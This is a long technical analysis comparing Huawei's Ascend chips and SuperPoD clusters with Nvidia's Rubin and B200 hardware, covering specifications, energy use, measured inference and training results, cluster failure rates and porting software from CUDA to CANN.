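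*Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) models prefill, the stage of inference that processes the prompt. Optical links between machines help most when a job needs more chips than the group that already has fast links. In one long-context case, the optical version is about 5.5 to 5.8 times as fast. On hardware whose fast group already has 576 GPUs, the speedup in the same case is only about 2 times. It rises to 8 times or more when the prompts reach a million tokens and the job needs 1,152 devices. Operators who serve prompts of that length therefore have a good reason to want a very large SuperPoD.

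Where arithmetic is the bottleneck, the modelled gains from a better network are modest, and for shorter texts they grow as the arithmetic gets faster. This partly undercuts Huawei's strategy, because slow chips spend more of their time computing, so a better network speeds them up less. Huawei needs the network more than Nvidia does because it has to connect more chips, but each of its chips may benefit less.

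Liao and colleagues also found small gains from extra bandwidth between cabinets when they simulated an 8,192-chip SuperPoD. Doubling that bandwidth improved training speed by 0.44% for texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Doubling it again gained 1.85% for texts of 64,000 to 10 million tokens. Most of the heavy traffic evidently stays within a 64-chip cabinet, except when the texts are very long.

That simulation predicts a much smaller loss from adding chips than Shou and colleagues' does. For a 2-trillion-parameter model, each chip in a cluster of about 64,000 did more than 95% as much work as in a cluster of about 1,000. In Shou and colleagues' results, the figure over the same range is 48%, even with the best group size. If the higher figure is right, using more chips can almost fully make up for weaker ones. Differences in the models and text lengths may explain some of the gap, and so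 may the batch size. If the batch grows with the cluster, each chip keeps the same amount of work and the MFU falls little, but beyond some size the extra text in each training step improves the model little.

### Can the machine train a 10-trillion-parameter model?

The 960E has enough memory. The 10 TB of weights would fill 1% of the machine's 1 PB of HBM. Training needs 160 TB, about 39 GB per chip, which leaves 840 TB for intermediate results. Liao said that the 10 to 40 trillion parameters Chinese laboratories are aiming for "kind of match up to the memory capacity and the size of the SuperPoD", according to Media OutReach Newswire. The 640 TB training state at the top of that range would still fit.

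Time is the problem. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token, two to run the model forwards and four to compute the corrections. Huawei hasn't said what kind of 10-trillion-parameter model it has in mind, so the following estimate rests on four assumptions:

- The model is a mixture of experts in which 300 billion parameters, or 3%, are active for each token.
- It trains on 50 trillion tokens.
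- The chips do all the arithmetic in FP8, at the specified 8 EFLOPS for 4,096 of them.
- The MFU is 30% at any cluster size. chinaresearchcollective, in *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode*, reports slightly more than that for a training run on the older 910C.

The run then needs 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations. One SuperPoD performs 2.4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and would take about 430 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 18 days.

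| Assumption changed | One SuperPoD of 4,096 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 430 days | 18 days |
| 100 billion active parameters | 145 days | 6 days |
| MFU of 15% | 870 days | 36 days |
| All 10 trillion parameters active | 40 years | 590 days |

The times also double if the chips have to use a 16-bit format at half the speed. If stoppages are not already counted in the 30% MFU and take up as much time as in the earlier estimate, 18 days becomes 25. Real projects also need many trial runs before the final one.

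Xu's 2025 projection for the larger Atlas 960 implies about 1,030 training tokens a second per chip, three times the rate in this example. At an MFU of 30%, that rate would match a model with just under 100 billion active parameters. Huawei's planners may have had a model of that size in mind, or they may have assumed a higher MFU.

In a cluster of 24 SuperPoDs, each could hold a full copy of the model, so only the averaged corrections would have to travel between them. At two bytes per correction, each chip would send about 9.4 GB per step, which takes 0.19 seconds at 400 Gbit/s. With a batch of 64 million tokens, the computing takes about 2 seconds, so the averaging adds at most a tenth to the time. If the batch is only 16 million tokens, the computing takes half a second, and the averaging adds more than a third unless the chips can do both at once.

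"Supports 10-trillion-parameter models" is therefore a fair description of the memory. A single SuperPoD could hold such a model and, on paper, run it for users with ample memory to spare. It could also fine-tune the model on a modest amount of new text. But a full training run would take more than a year, which few laboratories would accept, and Wang himself described clusters of 100,000 chips as standard for training leading models of this size. No one has yet trained a 10-trillion-parameter model on the 960E, because its Ascend 960 chips are not due to be ready until 2027.

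## How the published specifications compare with Nvidia's

Nvidia's newest chip, the Rubin GPU, is about 17 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT and nearly nine times as fast as the Ascend 960 planned for 2027. But Huawei's largest machines are about six times as fast as Nvidia's, because they hold 57 to 114 times as many chips.

Nvidia's current machine is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a single cabinet with 72 GPUs, which Nvidia lists as in full production. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia announced it in 2025 as the NVL144, counting the two dies in each GPU separately, and renamed it in 2026. Comparisons with an "NVL144" and with a Rubin "NVL72" therefore refer to the same machine.

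The table gives peak specifications, and "≈" marks figures calculated from them. Link bandwidth counts both directions. Huawei's power figures are what the cabinets can supply, while Nvidia's are shares of a whole data centre's 100 MW.

| | Chips | FP8 | FP4 | HBM | HBM bandwidth | Link bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chip** | | | | | | | |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | ≈1.6 kW |
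| Ascend 960DT | 1 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | ≈2.2 TB/s | not published |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1 | 17.5 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s | ≈2.5 kW |
| **One machine** | | | | | | | |
| Atlas 950, as shown | 1,024 | 1 EFLOPS | 2 EFLOPS | ≈147 TB | ≈4 PB/s | ≈2 PB/s | ≈1.6 MW |
| Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 8 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS | 1,152 TB | ≈33 PB/s | 16 PB/s | ≈12.8 MW |
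| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS | 16 EFLOPS | up to 1 PB | ≈39 PB/s | ≈9 PB/s | not published |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.26 EFLOPS | 2.52 EFLOPS | 20.7 TB | 1.4 PB/s | 0.216 PB/s | ≈0.18 MW |
| **One cluster** | | | | | | | |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 524,288 | 524 EFLOPS | ≈1,050 EFLOPS | ≈74 PB | ≈2,100 PB/s | varies with distance | not published |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | 1 million | 2,000 EFLOPS | 4,000 EFLOPS | ≈288 PB | ≈9,600 PB/s | varies with distance | not published |
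| Nvidia 100 MW data centre | 40,000 | 700 EFLOPS | 1,400 EFLOPS | 12 PB | 800 PB/s | varies with distance | 100 MW |

The figure for the 960DT's memory bandwidth comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the Atlas 950's power figure comes from Huawei's product page. Most of Huawei's other figures come from its roadmap and launch announcements.

### One chip

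Huawei's 960DT is much further behind Nvidia's Rubin GPU in arithmetic than in moving data. Rubin has 8.75 times the FP8 speed, but only twice the memory bandwidth and 1.4 times the link bandwidth. The two chips have the same amount of memory.

Memory bandwidth matters for generating text, which uses each number only a few times after reading it. To run at full speed, a Rubin has to do about 900 FP8 operations for every byte it reads from memory, and a 960DT about 200. On a job that does fewer than 200 operations per byte, memory limits both chips, and one Rubin is about as fast as two 960DTs.

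Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in arithmetic speed to reach a factor of about 17.5 in 2027, the ratio between Rubin and the 950. If Huawei delivers the 960DT in the first quarter of that year, as it now promises, the gap will soon halve. Even so, Epoch AI doesn't expect any Huawei chip to approach the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, until the Ascend 970 arrives in late 2028.

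Xu blames manufacturing for this gap and says Huawei's chip design is fine. The specifications partly support him. Current equipment can't print a die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Rubin's two compute dies have at most about twice the area of the 950's. TSMC also fits about twice as many transistors into each square millimetre. Together these advantages explain a factor of about four, but another factor of four in FP8 performance remains unexplained.

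The gap is much smaller in 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin reaches 4 PFLOPS and the fastest 950DT about 0.55, a ratio of 7.3, and differences in area and density account for all but a factor of less than two. Much of Nvidia's lead in FP8 and FP4 therefore seems to come from choosing to devote more of the chip to those formats. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's gain over the previous generation at about 3.5 times in FP8 and FP4 but only 1.6 times in 16-bit formats. An older process also limits clock speed and power, so these figures can't completely separate the effects of design from those of manufacturing.

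### One machine, and Huawei's "6.7 times"

According to Converge Digest, Xu claimed in September 2025 that the full-size Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power, 15 times the memory and 62 times the interconnect bandwidth of an NVL144. The published specifications give the same three ratios, but each ratio compares something slightly different.

The 6.7 ratio is Huawei's 8 EFLOPS divided by the 1.2 EFLOPS that Nvidia specified at the time, both in FP8. Nvidia has since raised its figure to 1.26 EFLOPS, which lowers the ratio to 6.3. In FP4, Huawei's 16 EFLOPS is 4.4 times Nvidia's headline figure of 3.6 EFLOPS.

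Xu's ratio for memory understates the Atlas 950's advantage. The Nvidia cabinet's total of about 75 TB includes up to 54 TB of ordinary memory attached to its CPUs. The Atlas 950 has 56 times as much HBM as the Nvidia cabinet.

The interconnect ratio is the most misleading of the three. In Nvidia's cabinet, all 72 GPUs can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever GPUs they send it to. Huawei's total is the sum of the speeds at which each chip can send data into the network, but distant chips share links that may be congested. Epoch AI points out that Huawei doesn't publish the bandwidth between two halves of the machine, which would show how much this matters.

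By the same calculation, the Atlas 960E also has 6.7 times the computing power of an NVL144, or 6.3 times by Nvidia's current figures, and the 1,024-chip Atlas 950 that Huawei showed in July 2026 has slightly less than an NVL144.

Nvidia's systems deliver far more computing power per cabinet than Huawei's Atlas 950. In *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super*, the industry analyst Peddie compares the Atlas 950's 16 EFLOPS in 160 cabinets with 18 EFLOPS in five Nvidia cabinets. This comparison slightly favours Nvidia because it uses the company's higher "sparse" FP4 rate. At the ordinary rate, Nvidia would need between six and seven cabinets to match the Atlas 950, so Huawei needs about 25 times as many.

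Huawei's strongest case is for jobs too big for one Nvidia cabinet. A Rubin GPU has 3 TB/s of bandwidth to the other GPUs in its cabinet but only 0.45 TB/s to the rest of the data centre. It takes about 457 Rubin GPUs to match a 960E's FP8 performance, and together they can send about 0.1 PB a second out of their cabinets. The 960E's optical engines can carry up to about 2.5 PB a second in each direction. Even if congestion wasted most of that, the 960E's chips could exchange data between cabinets several times as fast as the Rubin GPUs could.

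### One cluster

A cluster can be any size, so comparing clusters mostly shows how many chips each company chose to put in its example. The Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which Tom's Hardware described in 2025, joins 64 full-size SuperPoDs for a total of more than half a million chips. It would have three-quarters the FP8 speed of Nvidia's 40,000-GPU example. About 30,000 Rubin GPUs in 416 cabinets would match the speed of Huawei's 10,240 cabinets.

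The million-chip Atlas 960 cluster's 2,000 EFLOPS in FP8 equal the computing power of about 114,000 Rubin GPUs, or nearly three of Nvidia's 100 MW data centres. At the chip's FP4 rate, the cluster would reach 4,000 EFLOPS, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* mislabels the FP8 figure as FP4.

A more useful comparison is how many chips a particular job needs. Nvidia projects that training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as previous-generation GPUs, but it doesn't give the number. If 300 billion parameters are active for each token and both companies' clusters reach a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 30%, the job needs about 13,000 Rubin GPUs or 116,000 Ascend 960 chips. Huawei's standard cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore do roughly the work of 11,400 Rubin GPUs.

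### What the peak rates leave out

Nvidia lists two FP4 speeds for Rubin, 35 PFLOPS "dense" and 50 PFLOPS "sparse". The sparse rate counts multiplications that the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. A model benefits only if enough of its numbers are zero, in a pattern that the hardware can use. Epoch AI treats Huawei's rates as dense, so Rubin's dense rate is the fair comparison. It is 17.5 times the 950DT's rate, while the sparse rate would put the ratio at 25.

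Huawei's headline figures describe the fastest version of its 950DT chip, and some buyers will get a slower one. Huawei's Atlas 650E server has eight 950DTs that together reach 6.43 PFLOPS in FP8 and 12.48 in FP4. That is about 0.8 and 1.56 PFLOPS per chip, roughly a fifth below the roadmap speeds. Each chip also has 96 GB of memory instead of 144. If Huawei built the 1,024-chip Atlas 950 with this version, it would have about 65% of one Nvidia cabinet's FP8 speed.

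Nvidia's specifications have changed too. A table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* listed Rubin with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of link bandwidth. Nvidia has since cut these figures by 13% and 17% respectively. The Ascend 960 is further from reaching customers than Rubin was when that table was published, so its specifications could easily change.

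How close a real program gets to the peak rate depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites tests by SemiAnalysis in which two inference programs ran on the same type of Nvidia cabinet and answered each user at about the same speed. One produced 1,920 tokens a second per GPU and the other produced 9,228, nearly five times as many.

Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Huawei has tried to make the 950 easier to program by adding hardware support for CUDA's way of running many threads at once, but Epoch AI still expects the gap between the two companies' chips to be wider in practice than the specifications suggest.

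Nvidia's lead is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the generation before Rubin. The B300 does 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, almost seven times as much as the 950DT, but only 3.4 times as much per dollar. The two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei hasn't published a price for the 950DT, so these ratios depend on Epoch AI's assumption. At $10,000, the 950DT would offer more bandwidth per dollar than the B300 but still less arithmetic.

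### Energy per operation

In the best-known power comparison, from April 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's 384-chip machine used 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. It was 1.67 times as fast in a 16-bit format, so each operation took about 2.5 times as much energy. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the energy per operation at 2.3 times Nvidia's. The gap was smaller for memory, with Huawei's machine using 1.9 times as much power per unit of bandwidth and 1.2 times as much per unit of capacity.

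For the Atlas 950, Huawei lists a 100 kW power supply, apparently for each cabinet of 64 chips. At full load, that would be about 1.6 kW per chip and 1.6 pJ per FP8 operation. Nvidia's 100 MW data centre has 2.5 kW per GPU, or 0.14 pJ per operation, so the Atlas 950 would use 11 times as much energy per operation.

The true gap is probably smaller, because a power supply has to have some capacity in reserve. If the cabinet actually drew 100 kW, it would be less efficient in 16-bit arithmetic than the 384-chip machine. The Atlas 350, a plug-in card with a slower 950 chip, gives a lower estimate. Huawei rates it at under 600 W and 804 TFLOPS in FP8, which is up to 0.75 pJ per operation, about five times Nvidia's figure. This comparison favours Huawei, because the card's figure leaves out the rest of the machine and its cooling, while Nvidia's covers a whole data centre.

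Huawei's energy disadvantage in FP8 is probably a factor of between five and eleven. For the same products in 16-bit arithmetic, it is a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which is close to the old estimate of 2.5. The disadvantage seems to have grown mainly in the low-precision formats that Nvidia has concentrated on.

No total power figure has been published for the 960E, only the 550 kW that its optics are meant to save. Epoch AI believes that Huawei makes the 950 and the 960 on the same manufacturing process, so doubling the speed probably takes more silicon and power. If the energy per operation stays the same, the 960E will need between 6 and 12.5 MW at full speed, and the optical saving would be 4 to 9% of that. The 457 Rubin GPUs that match its FP8 performance would need about 1.1 MW.

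Electricity is still a small cost next to the chips. Running a full-size Atlas 950 at 12.8 MW for a year would cost about $9 million, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cluster's 8,192 chips would cost $164 million at Epoch AI's assumed price. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that power inefficiency was not a major obstacle for Huawei because China has plenty of power but is short of chips.

### System or chip?

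Huawei's case for comparing whole systems is strongest for jobs that need hundreds of fast GPUs or more and exchange a lot of data between them, because an Nvidia cabinet holds only 72. SemiAnalysis judged in 2025 that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in how many it could join with fast links. Google also links up to 9,216 of its own chips in a group, though it wires them differently. Tao accepts that Chinese chips may be eight to ten years behind Nvidia's on some measures but argues that system engineering can make up the difference.

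The 960E may keep this advantage for a while. 董 (2026) reports in *华为全联接大会* that an air-cooled version of the 960 SuperPoD will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the fourth. Nvidia plans to connect 576 GPUs in its next-generation Rubin Ultra systems, but these are not expected until 2028, according to recent reports cited by Epoch AI.

Critics prefer to compare chip counts, power use and cost because the buyer has to pay for every chip and watt. Adding cabinets makes a cluster faster, so a ratio of 6.7 is not very informative without the 8,192 chips that produced it. For jobs that fit in one Nvidia cabinet, or that divide into parts that do, Huawei's larger group brings little benefit, and the buyer still pays for the extra hardware. How often jobs fit this way depends on the model, and the simulations differ on how large a group is worth having.

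SemiAnalysis' point about power also counts against Huawei. If China lacks chips, a strategy that needs more of them uses more of its scarcest resource. To match 457 Rubin GPUs in FP8, Huawei needs 4,096 Ascend 960s and about nine times as much HBM, which Epoch AI considers the main limit on Huawei's production. The extra memory is useful for very large models and for generating text. For training that depends mainly on arithmetic, much of it is there only because Huawei needs more chips to make up for their lower speed.

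## What has been measured on earlier Ascend clusters

Huawei gave no measured speeds for the Atlas 960E at its launch, so the available measurements come from older Ascend machines. In December 2026, the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek published data from live use showing that one competing chip, probably Nvidia's B200, did the work of about 2.4 to 3 Ascend 950DTs. Based on the chips' specifications, the ratio would be more than five to one. In training, Huawei reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of peak computing speed put to use, of 30% on about 6,000 older chips. The largest SuperPoD used for any of these results has 384 chips.

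### Running DeepSeek-R1 on the 384-chip machine

The most detailed test of a SuperPoD is in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI cloud company. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 32 of the machine's servers. Twelve servers handled prefill and the other 20 handled decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer one token at a time. Those 20 servers have 160 NPUs with two dies each, so each of the 320 dies could hold a single expert.

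An operator can raise the total output of a decode server by handling more requests at once, but each user then waits longer for every token. The team measured this trade-off with prompts of 4,096 tokens:

| Target delay per token | Requests per NPU | Measured delay | Tokens per second per NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 49.4 ms | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 24 | 24.6 ms | 974 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 14.9 ms | 538 |

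Each user gets about 20 tokens a second at 49.4 ms per token and 67 at 14.9 ms, but the NPU's total output is 72% lower at the faster speed. The results also depend on the team's assumption that 70% of the extra tokens the model predicts, one at each step, are correct.

Published results for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, range from 1,850 to 2,325 tokens a second at about 50 ms. The Ascend 910C was therefore roughly level with the H800 in decode. In prefill, the measured rate was 5,655 tokens a second per NPU, compared with 6,288 for an H100 running the serving program SGLang. The paper's headline prefill figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across the experts.

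DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes some 74 billion operations. By that count, the chip ran at about 28% of its 8-bit peak in prefill but only 10% in decode. Because decode leaves most of the chip's arithmetic speed unused, a lower peak matters little there, which is one reason Huawei's chips compare better in generating text than in their specifications.

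### What the fast links and shared memory added

When a user continues a conversation, the model has already processed most of the text. An operator can store the intermediate results of that processing, called the KV cache, and load them instead of computing them again. Zuo and colleagues kept the cache in the memory attached to the servers' CPUs, where every NPU could read it over UnifiedBus. With 90% of each prompt in the cache, prefill throughput was 2.28 times as high as with no cache, and the wait for the first token fell by 1.5 seconds, or 59%.

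A cache would help on any network, so the team repeated the test over the machine's ordinary data-centre network. Throughput over UnifiedBus was up to 1.52 times that over the ordinary network, which is the clearest measurement of what the shared memory itself contributes.

Another experiment tested how much time the chips lost to communication by splitting each batch in two, so that one half could compute while the other exchanged data. This raised decode throughput by only 6 to 9%, whereas SGLang's developers had reported a 35% gain from the same technique on H100 clusters. The team attributes the smaller gain to UnifiedBus, because the chips already spent less time waiting for data. But the comparison also suggests that good software can recover much of the throughput lost to slower links, at least in this kind of work.

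### DeepSeek's live traffic on the Ascend 950

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. The company said the system was already handling substantial production traffic on Ascend 950 hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Substantial traffic could be anything from a tenth of DeepSeek's total to most of it.

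DeepSeek also published two hours of operating data, alongside figures for an unnamed competing product. In *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, 赵 (2026) infers that the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code supports that generation of chips. The figures in the table come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026).

| Per card | Ascend 950DT | Competitor | Ascend's share |
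|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, not counting cached text | 26,030 tokens/s | 77,740 tokens/s | 33% |
| Decode | 7,409 tokens/s | 17,840 tokens/s | 42% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | – |
| Revenue per hour at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

The wait was only 277 ms for prompts that averaged 98,440 tokens because most of each prompt was already cached. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives a cache hit rate of 97.2%, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. At 26,030 tokens a second, a single card would need almost four seconds to process the whole prompt.

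DeepSeek's announcement places the system in the world's top tier for both low delay and economy, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. The claim about delay is easier to accept than the one about economy, since the competitor generates 2.7 times as much revenue per card. If the cards cost what Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT and the B300 ($20,000 and $40,000), the Ascend generates about three-quarters as much revenue per dollar spent on chips as the competitor. HardverFokusz.hu reports that DeepSeek's chief, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind.

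The machine connects 128 chips, an eighth as many as the Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July. It seems to use the slower version of the 950DT. 赵 reports that DeepSeek's attention software reaches 425 TFLOPS in prefill and 372 in decode, or 98.5% and 86.1% of the chip's peak. Both results imply a peak of about 432 TFLOPS, roughly a fifth below the 16-bit speed of the fastest 950DT.

### Why the gap grows with the load

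钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* compares the 950DT and the B200 at different loads. The numbers are approximate because a columnist read them by eye from charts DeepSeek published. Both tests used 64 cards and contexts of about 130,000 tokens.

| Requests per card | Ascend 950DT, tokens/s | B200, tokens/s | Ascend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
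| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The B200 has 5.6 times the FP8 speed of this 950DT but only twice the memory bandwidth. The columnist attributes the near-tie at 8 requests to software, because DeepSeek's engineers reduced the data each step has to move. That can't fully explain it, because if reading memory took most of the time on both chips, the Ascend would reach about 50% of the B200's performance, not 93%. At this light load, both chips probably spend most of each step on delays that depend on neither arithmetic nor memory speed, such as exchanging tokens between cards and starting the next operation. At 256 requests the share falls well below 50%, a sign that the B200's faster arithmetic has begun to matter.

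Few operators could afford to run at 8 requests per card. DeepSeek's live data works out to about 54 requests per card (7,409 tokens a second per card, divided by 138 per user). The Ascend's share there was 42%, slightly lower than the charts suggest for that load.

The Ascend's prefill speed stayed between 36% and 38% of the B200's as the batch grew fourfold. That is about twice the 18% ratio of their peak speeds, although prefill relies on arithmetic. The B200 apparently leaves more of its peak unused. DeepSeek's attention software runs at 1,350 TFLOPS on the B200 in prefill, about 60% of the chip's 16-bit peak if that peak is half the FP8 figure, while the Ascend version comes close to its chip's limit.

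These results go against Epoch AI's expectation that the gap would be wider in practice than on paper. But they come from a laboratory that designed the model and spent months tuning the software for this chip, and they cover only inference.

Energy use is less certain. A widely shared comparison from July 2026 gave the 950DT more tokens per watt than Nvidia's B300, but 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026) reports that it was calculated from specifications without running either chip. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) measured a 950PR drawing 203 W with no program running, about a third of the 600 W limit that Huawei gives for its Atlas 350 card. A strategy that needs more chips also uses more power on idle ones when demand is low.

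### Training on about 6,000 chips

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) reports training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend NPUs. The run reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 30.0% and processed 1.46 million tokens a second, compared with 18.9% and 0.61 million tokens a second on an earlier setup with about 4,000 NPUs. Throughput rose by a factor of 2.4. The extra chips account for a factor of 1.5, and better software accounts for the rest.

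The cluster was apparently an ordinary one of eight-chip servers, not a SuperPoD, since the links between servers were much slower than those inside them and the team simulated the Ascend 910B. The team split each layer across eight chips, which kept the heaviest traffic inside one server, and spread the layers over 16 successive stages.

The team added its improvements one after another and recorded the MFU gain over the starting point:

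| Improvement | Total gain in MFU | Implied MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 18.9% |
| Recomputing or moving some intermediate results to save memory | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with computing | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Getting the CPUs to issue work faster | 49.2% | 28.2% |
| Merging small operations into larger ones | 58.7% | 30.0% |

Overlapping communication accounts for less than a quarter of the total gain. Each step's apparent contribution depends on the order of the steps, but most of the improvement came from changes that faster links would not have replaced. The team also overlapped 95% of the communication between chips with computing, so a SuperPoD could have saved little more of that time. The cheaper design did well at 6,000 chips, but this doesn't refute the case for large SuperPoDs, which rests on bigger clusters and longer texts.

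The experiment is also a rare check on Huawei's simulator, which predicted 15.49 seconds for a forward and backward pass that took the real cluster 17.20. In a smaller test on 128 NPUs, it predicted 3.03 seconds and the measured time was 3.40. Both predictions were about 10% too fast because the simulator assumed perfectly even work and ideal overlap. An error of that size would not erase the 2.75-fold gain that Huawei simulated for 100,000 chips, but that simulated cluster is 16 times as large as the larger one tested, and uneven work probably slows bigger clusters more.

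### Models trained on Ascend in 2026

Huawei has since released openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that it did all the pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, on Ascend 910B chips without Nvidia GPUs. The 910B is older than the chips in Huawei's SuperPoDs. The model is evidence that Ascend clusters can complete a large training run, but not that joining more chips in one SuperPoD makes the run faster.

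There is less evidence from outside Huawei. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance* reports that a research team that included Huawei used Ascend 910C chips for the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Post-training turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant and usually needs far less computing than the original training. Huawei said its processors had also played a part in the original training of DeepSeek V4, but Quartz (2026) notes that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown.

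The only evidence on the 950DT comes from Xu. According to Media OutReach Newswire, he told journalists in September 2026 that test results for training were "pretty good" and that he expected many developers to train on 950DT SuperPoDs from 2027.

### How often a large cluster stops

A well-documented rate of interruptions comes from Nvidia hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 run, which 陶 cites, stopped about every 3.1 hours on 16,000 GPUs. If failures are independent and equally likely on every chip, the average time between stops falls in proportion to the number of chips *N*:

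M = 49,500 hours / N

Each GPU, with its share of servers and network, would therefore cause a stop about once every 5.6 years.

To limit the damage, a training program regularly saves its state, so that after a fault it repeats only the work since the last save. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. If a save takes *C* and the program saves once every *t*, the share of time lost is about

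C/t + t/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the repeated work, which averages half an interval per stop. The loss is smallest, at √(2C/M), when t = √(2CM), a result John Young published in 1974. The table assumes that a save takes 30 seconds and that Ascend systems fail as often as Meta's did.

| Chips in the job | Average time between stops | Best interval between saves | Time lost to saving and repeating |
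|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 5.4 days | 88 minutes | 1% |
| 4,096 | 12 hours | 27 minutes | 4% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 18% |
| 256,000 | 12 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 1.7 minutes | more than half |

Locating a network fault and starting to move the work adds the 13 minutes that Liao and colleagues reported. In a job on all 256,000 chips of the cluster Huawei is deploying, the next stop would come, on average, before that was done. A single job of that size can't work if every chip halts at each fault. Either the software has to keep the healthy chips running, or the operator has to divide the cluster among several jobs.

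For a single 960E, these losses are tolerable even without the 99.8% availability that Huawei claims for it.

### Moving from CUDA to CANN

A program for an AI chip consists largely of kernels, short routines that each perform one kind of calculation. Developers have tuned their kernels for Nvidia's CUDA over many years, and often have to rewrite them to move a model to Huawei's CANN. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Liu Dingding, who describes adapting Ascend as slow work with high barriers and slow returns.

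HiSilicon makes a similar point in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). It says the main obstacle was software, not hardware, and that this changed over the previous 18 months. It argues that new model designs have forced laboratories to rewrite their low-level software anyway, so they rely less on what CUDA already provides. HiSilicon has an interest in arguing this because it designs the chips, but events around DeepSeek V4 support the argument. Huawei documented support for the model on the day of its release, while Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, did not run it well, and SemiAnalysis had to repair some of its code.

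In September 2025, DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, that supported CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend chips, from the first day, according to Tom's Hardware. V4 followed in April 2026. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it had tested the model's method of spreading experts across chips on two hardware platforms. Huawei said in a livestream that its whole SuperNode line was "fully adapted" to run V4, according to the South China Morning Post.

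Until then, other developers could use the model but had little of the engineering behind it. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support in six of its basic tools, including libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Three weeks later it released DeepInfer, a program for serving models on both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). The December release added the production code for Ascend. 钛媒体's columnist reports that the public version lacks some hand-written code and can be up to 5% slower overall.

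*DeepSeek V4 Flash*, from the documentation for the open-source serving program vLLM, shows how to run a compressed version of the model of that name on a single older Ascend server with eight 128 GB chips, which is an easier option for smaller users. Huawei has also opened the source code of CANN, which according to 陶 had more than 3,500 active developers a month by August 2026.

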